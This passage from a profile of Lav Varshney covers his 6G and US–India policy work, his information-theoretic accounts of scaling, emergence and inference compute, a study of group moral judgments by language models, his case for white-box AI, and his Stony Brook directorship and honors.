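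Ten governments issued a joint statement on 6G the following February, almost six months after he left: the United States, Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom (NTIA, *Joint Statement Endorsing Principles for 6G*, 2024). They wanted networks that fail safely and recover quickly, equipment from different suppliers that works together, and industry-led technical standards. They declared that they intended to adopt policies along these lines, but did not set any standards themselves.

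The statement's six headings closely match the themes that NSF listed for the April 2023 meeting, and one, "Secure, Resilient, and Protective of Privacy", is identical. This supports Varshney's account that the statement grew out of the meeting he helped organize. How much of the final wording is his is unclear, since ten governments had to agree on it.

Work on the subject has continued under President Trump. In October 2025, research alliances from several countries issued a declaration with a title similar to that of the 2024 statement, 5G-PPP (2025) reported. In September 2026, India joined the United States and 24 other countries in an initiative on 6G security and competitiveness, according to News On AIR's *India joins 24 countries in global initiative on 6G technology* (2026). The initiative's aims overlap with those of the 2024 statement, but it may have started separately.

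### The task forces with India

The US–India work covered future networks and Open RAN, a way of building present ones. A radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest of a mobile network. Operators have usually bought this equipment as a package from one supplier. Open RAN uses common interfaces so that an operator can combine parts from several suppliers.

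President Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched two task forces during Modi's state visit in June 2023, one on deploying Open RAN and one on 5G and 6G research. The White House's *Republic of India Official State Visit to the United States* (2023) lists their aims as lower costs and more secure, resilient networks. The US Next G Alliance and India's Bharat 6G Alliance, both industry groups, were to lead the cooperation between companies. This fits Varshney's description of one group for research and one for industry. He argued that two of the world's three largest markets could spread more open and secure wireless technology by working together.

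In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India* (2023), issued eight days after his year ended, the two leaders welcomed a memorandum between the industry groups and said that a US manufacturer would test 5G Open RAN equipment with a leading Indian operator. In February 2025 Trump and Modi replaced iCET, the countries' broader technology partnership, with one called TRUST, according to India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. It is unclear whether the task forces continued after the change, but both industry groups signed the October 2025 declaration on 6G.

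### His case for scientists in government

Laws asked Varshney whether policy or research was easier. He answered that a researcher heads into the unknown, and that turning a problem into mathematics is fun. At the highest levels of government, he said, "the impact is almost automatic", but winning everyone's support is hard. Policymakers spend their days working out what different people want and trying to reconcile that with their own view of what is best for the country. In the *Issues* interview, he added that policy is not a closed system in which one can prove theorems.

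"Almost automatic" seems too optimistic. The executive order reached every major agency, but the next president revoked it on his first day in office. The 6G work appears to have lasted better, perhaps because both administrations wanted it.

Varshney would like more scientists and engineers to serve in government, because their training and experience give them a different perspective. He also thinks the government needs more analysts who can spot useful research that nobody is funding. Agencies such as the Department of Energy pay for research that serves their missions, while the NSF pays for research driven by curiosity. Varshney is most interested in work between the two, sometimes called "Jeffersonian science", where researchers follow their curiosity on questions whose answers would directly help a mission. He says academics overlook many problems because they never hear about them.

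The compute threshold illustrates why such expertise matters, whoever drafted it. Officials had to choose a number before researchers knew how compute translates into capability. A scientist could have told them how uncertain any number was, though not which one was right.

Varshney also thinks that people underrate their own fitness to serve. At a meeting in the Oval Office, Biden said he had asked a former professor at the University of Delaware whether to run for the Senate. The professor replied that even if Biden felt unqualified, he was probably better than the others who might run. Varshney told Laws that the same is true of many people.

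## What has he worked on and argued for since leaving the White House?

When Varshney returned to Illinois in the fall of 2023, nobody knew exactly how resources lead to capabilities, the problem behind the compute threshold. He told Issues in Science and Technology that policymakers may therefore be working "a little bit blindly", and he wanted a mathematical map from resources to capabilities.

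His main attempt at one is a theory he developed with Anuj Nayak, also at Illinois. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) tries to explain three patterns that researchers had seen as language models grew. The first is the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, that the best way to use more computing power for training is to enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. The second is emergence, where an ability missing from smaller models appears abruptly in larger ones. The third is plateauing, where performance on some tasks stops improving for a while as models grow.

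### Learning as a kind of decoding

The theory starts with a set of texts and a set of concepts. A line joins each text to the concepts a language model could learn from it, about six per text in the researchers' main example. The number of concepts the model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, and the number of texts is proportional to the amount of training data.

A language model can learn a concept from a text only if it already knows every other concept in the text. Suppose one text is about fractions, a second uses fractions to explain percentages, and a third uses percentages to explain compound interest. The model learns fractions from the first text, which lets it learn percentages from the second and then compound interest from the third. Without the first text, it learns none of the three.

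An LDPC decoder fills in missing bits the same way. Each group's total must be even, so the decoder can recover a missing bit from a group only if it knows all the other bits in that group. Because of this similarity, Nayak and Varshney could use formulas coding theorists had already worked out, including some for codes of limited length.

With a fixed training budget, a bigger model must be trained on less data. A model with room for only a few concepts learns them all before the data runs out, so the remaining texts are wasted. A model with room for too many never makes much progress, because nearly every text contains several concepts it hasn't learned.

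The change from one case to the other is abrupt. For very large sets with six concepts per text, the process stalls with about a tenth of the concepts learned when there are four texts per concept, but learns nearly all of them when there are five. The tipping point is about 4.5, and the best plan is to make the model as big as possible while keeping the ratio of texts to concepts just above that. This ratio doesn't change with the budget, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a model ten times as large and ten times as much data. This is the Chinchilla rule, and Nayak and Varshney proved that it holds in their theory as budgets become very large.

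That is a real advance on two earlier theories of this type, by Arora and Goyal and by Liao and colleagues, which assumed the rule. The match to Chinchilla's actual size is much less impressive. To get it, Nayak and Varshney set each concept at 200,000 parameters and each text at 800,000 tokens. With these values, 4.5 texts per concept works out to about 18 tokens per parameter, close to the roughly 20 that DeepMind found. But 800,000 tokens is roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and it's hard to believe a text that long teaches only six concepts.

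### Why abilities might appear suddenly

The theory needs a second layer to explain emergence, in which concepts support skills and basic skills support advanced ones. Two skills become linked once they appear together often enough in the training data, provided the model has the skills they build on. The theory also assumes that a model can combine two skills linked only through a chain of other skills.

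In a large random network, a giant cluster forms once the average number of links per skill, k, passes 1. The share of skills inside the cluster, g, satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−kg)

If a task needs five skills, the model can certainly do it when all five are in the cluster, which has probability g⁵:

| Links per skill | Share of skills in the cluster | Minimum success rate on a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
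| 1 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

Plateaus arise when a task draws on skills from widely separated levels. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of a test's questions need fairly basic skills, 40% need harder ones and 20% need very advanced ones. Accuracy climbs to about 40%, levels off, climbs to about 80%, levels off again and then rises once more. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may be a sign of another jump. Accuracy may also never rise again, and the theory can't be used to tell which will happen without knowing what skills the remaining questions require.

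Some researchers think emergence is largely an illusion produced by all-or-nothing scoring. Nayak and Varshney accept that scoring matters but argue that the underlying ability to combine skills also jumps. Their equations support both views. At 1.5 links per skill, scores would be 58% on a test of single skills and 7% on the five-skill test, so much of the apparent suddenness comes from the test, although the appearance of the cluster does not.

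Nayak and Varshney did not train any language models to test their theory, and nobody has counted the concepts or skills in a real model. The theory also leaves out training time, so it cannot explain "grokking", where a model suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes a more testable approach, starting from properties that researchers can measure in ordinary text.

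Varshney's theory offers regulators an explanation of why a dangerous ability might appear with little warning as compute grows. They can't yet use it to predict how much compute that would take, because the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured.

### Compute spent on answering

Language models use compute not only in training but also each time they answer a question, which is called inference compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they work through many steps before they answer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) extended the theory from training to inference compute in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*.

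They treat reasoning as a walk among skills. A task requires a specific sequence of skills, and at each step the model has some chance of picking the right one and applying it correctly. If a task needs three skills and each step has a 50% chance of making progress, the model finishes within three steps 12.5% of the time, six steps 66% of the time, and ten steps 95% of the time.

Longer reasoning can also make a larger model's advantage visible. If a small model has a 1% chance per step of completing a skill and a larger one has a 2% chance, they look equally incapable after one step. After 50 steps, the small model has succeeded 39% of the time and the larger one 64%. An ability can therefore seem to emerge because people let the model reason for longer.

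The theory also covers repeated attempts. For example, a model might get one yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and another right 30% of the time. If a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the model's score approaches 100% with enough attempts. If the model instead goes with its most common answer, its score approaches 50%, because it ends up consistently right on the first question and consistently wrong on the second.

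Ellis-Mohr and colleagues matched curves of this kind to published results for several models on a mathematics benchmark. They chose the parameters to fit those results, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The basic version also assumes perfect memory and perfect checking, which real systems lack.

The policy argument is more persuasive. Rules such as the EU's AI Act use thresholds of training compute (10²⁵ operations in that case), as the 2023 US executive order did. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that such rules can underestimate a model that does much of its work at inference. Developers may not record exactly how much compute they used, and they can "distill" a large model's abilities into a small one that falls under the limit. As a better though still imperfect measure, the three suggest

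a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They don't give values for a and b. The score would also be hard to set in practice, because training compute is fixed once training ends, but users decide how much inference compute to use and can use more next year. A regulator would have to guess at future use or base the score on the most anyone could plausibly afford.

### Do groups of models make different moral judgments?

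Varshney's most direct recent study of how models behave is *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether language models become more willing to harm one person for the good of many after discussing the choice in a group. He is the last of the five authors, and they presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

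Psychologists had already seen this shift in groups of people. The researchers gave six models standard moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Each group talked for six rounds and tried to reach agreement. The models rated the harmful act from 1 to 7 for how acceptable it was, and the researchers ran every trial three times.

Groups gave higher ratings when the harm was direct and personal, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Discussion did not significantly change ratings for impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly.

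The researchers also estimated the effect for each model. Converted from their log-odds, the results are:

| Model | Factor by which discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 (significant only in groups of three) |

The main result is fairly convincing because all six moved the same way. Thinking longer might cause some of the shift by itself, since a group discussion involves much more deliberation than a single answer. But QwQ and Qwen3 are reasoning models that already deliberate alone, and they shifted too.

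The explanation for the shift is much less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates willingness to cause harm from impartiality, meaning equal concern for strangers and friends. Willingness to cause harm rose significantly in five of the six models. The paper's text also reports that impartiality rose across the models as a whole, but its table shows no significant rise in any model and significant falls in three. Unless the table's signs are reversed, the text and table are hard to reconcile, and the claim that some groups became more impartial should be rechecked.

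Whatever the explanation, testing AI agents one at a time could miss how they behave as a group, and companies increasingly have several agents work together. Keshmirian and colleagues recommend testing groups as well, and trying out agents whose job is to disagree. Their groups contained only copies of one model, so it is still unknown how groups of different models would behave.

### The case for white-box AI

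Varshney has publicly argued for what he calls white-box AI, systems whose inner workings people can read and control. In 2024 he told Issues in Science and Technology that it is "the future for nearly all applications". He also thinks a country's competitiveness depends on spreading AI through every industry as well as on inventing it, and he gave the two companies he helps run as examples.

Varshney co-founded Kocree, which makes software for creating music together. The software uses information lattice learning to take songs apart so that people can recombine the pieces. The method needs little data, and he contrasted this with "stealing and scraping everything on the internet". He also said making music this way seems to improve people's wellbeing and could build "cultural wealth" in historically exploited communities, but he gave no figures for either claim.

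Discussing the wastewater company Ensaras, Varshney emphasized safety, saying that a system that misclassifies wastewater could cause a cholera epidemic or serious environmental damage. He didn't explain how the company's models work or how easily people can understand them.

He mentioned his own work on language models at Salesforce and said he could "definitely see their place in a variety of applications".

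The main difficulty with his position is the limited range of tasks that readable methods have been shown to handle. One large language model can write code, summarize a contract and explain a chord progression. Information lattice learning found many of the rules in Bach's chorales, but only after its designers chose the basic operations it could use. Nobody has shown that a readable method can handle open-ended language, so his claim about "nearly all applications" looks considerably overstated. Large models may also end up producing the readable systems, since they can write short programs for people to inspect.

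His case is better for narrow jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. A treatment plant's control system doesn't need abilities unrelated to running the plant, and operators have good reason to want to know why it made a decision. A direct comparison of accuracy on jobs like this would help, but he did not offer one.

Varshney's own research has not followed his prediction very closely. The University of Illinois publication list has six of his papers at selective computing conferences from August 2024 to March 2026, and five are about language models or systems built on them. He has also continued the other line of work, including in a 2025 paper with Haizi Yu, Igor Mineyev and James Evans on learning from a single example.

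### Stony Brook

Varshney became the first director of Stony Brook's AI Innovation Institute on August 1, 2025. The institute grew out of a smaller engineering institute that the computer scientist Steve Skiena founded in 2018 (Lejuez, 2025, *Welcoming the inaugural director of the AI Innovation Institute to Stony Brook*). Skiena ran the new institute until Varshney arrived and chaired the search committee for a director.

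With the job came the Della Pietra Infinity chair, a new endowed professorship paid for by two Della Pietra family foundations.

In Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute's *Director Lav Varshney shares his vision for Stony Brook's AI Innovation Institute* (2025), Varshney describes the institute's research mission as "T-shaped", combining a strong core of work on algorithms, architectures and mathematical foundations with the spread of AI into nearly every industry and academic field. He also wants the larger projects to be "Jeffersonian science", the mix of curiosity and practical purpose that he had urged on the government. He compares working out how each department should cover AI to the older effort to teach writing in every subject.

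The institute's members can use Empire AI, a computing project funded by New York State in which Stony Brook is a core partner. The university put the state's investment at $250 million in June 2025, and the institute put it at $400 million that November. By then, researchers across the university were using the first allocation of computing time.

Much of this was still a plan in late 2025, but some programs have followed. In May 2026 the Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute (2026) announced a six-week paid research program for undergraduates. SUNY, the state university system, lists Varshney as the lead on ten seed grants for AI research running from August 2026 to July 2027. He also led a one-year project on energy-efficient quantum computing. He is helping to lead an "AI Growth Academy" that the Long Island Association Foundation funds and that was due to run from April to September 2026.

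He has several other positions:

| Organization | Role | Dates found |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation | Appointment, title not given | Listed by June 2025, still current in Stony Brook's biography |
| Brookhaven National Laboratory | Computational scientist, joint appointment | Began while he was at Illinois, still current in the same biography |
| Kellogg School of Management, Northwestern University | Visiting scholar | Current in June 2025, since ended |
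| University of Illinois | Adjunct associate professor | Listed in July 2026 |
| AI and Faith | Advisor | Joined May 2026 |

### Honors

The earliest awards below are listed in his IEEE Information Theory Society profile, those from 2014 and 2016 on nanoHUB, and the later ones in Stony Brook AI Innovation Institute's *Lav R. Varshney*. Several listings leave out which piece of work won the award.

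| Year | Honor | Work honored |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 (thesis) | Ernst A. Guillemin Thesis Award, MIT | Master's thesis, *Optimal Information Storage* |
| 2006 | Capocelli Prize | A paper at the Data Compression Conference |
| 2010 (thesis) | Jin-Au Kong Award, MIT, honorable mention | Doctoral thesis, *Unreliable and resource-constrained decoding* |
| 2014 | IBM Faculty Award | Not named |
| 2014, 2016 | Bell Labs Prize, finalist | Not named |
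| 2022 | Healthy Longevity QuickFire Challenge, National Academy of Medicine | Not named |
| 2024 | IEEE Micro Top Pick | *Programmable Olfactory Computing*, with Bleier, Wezelis and Kumar |
| 2025 | Best Short Paper, International Conference on Computational Creativity | Title not named |
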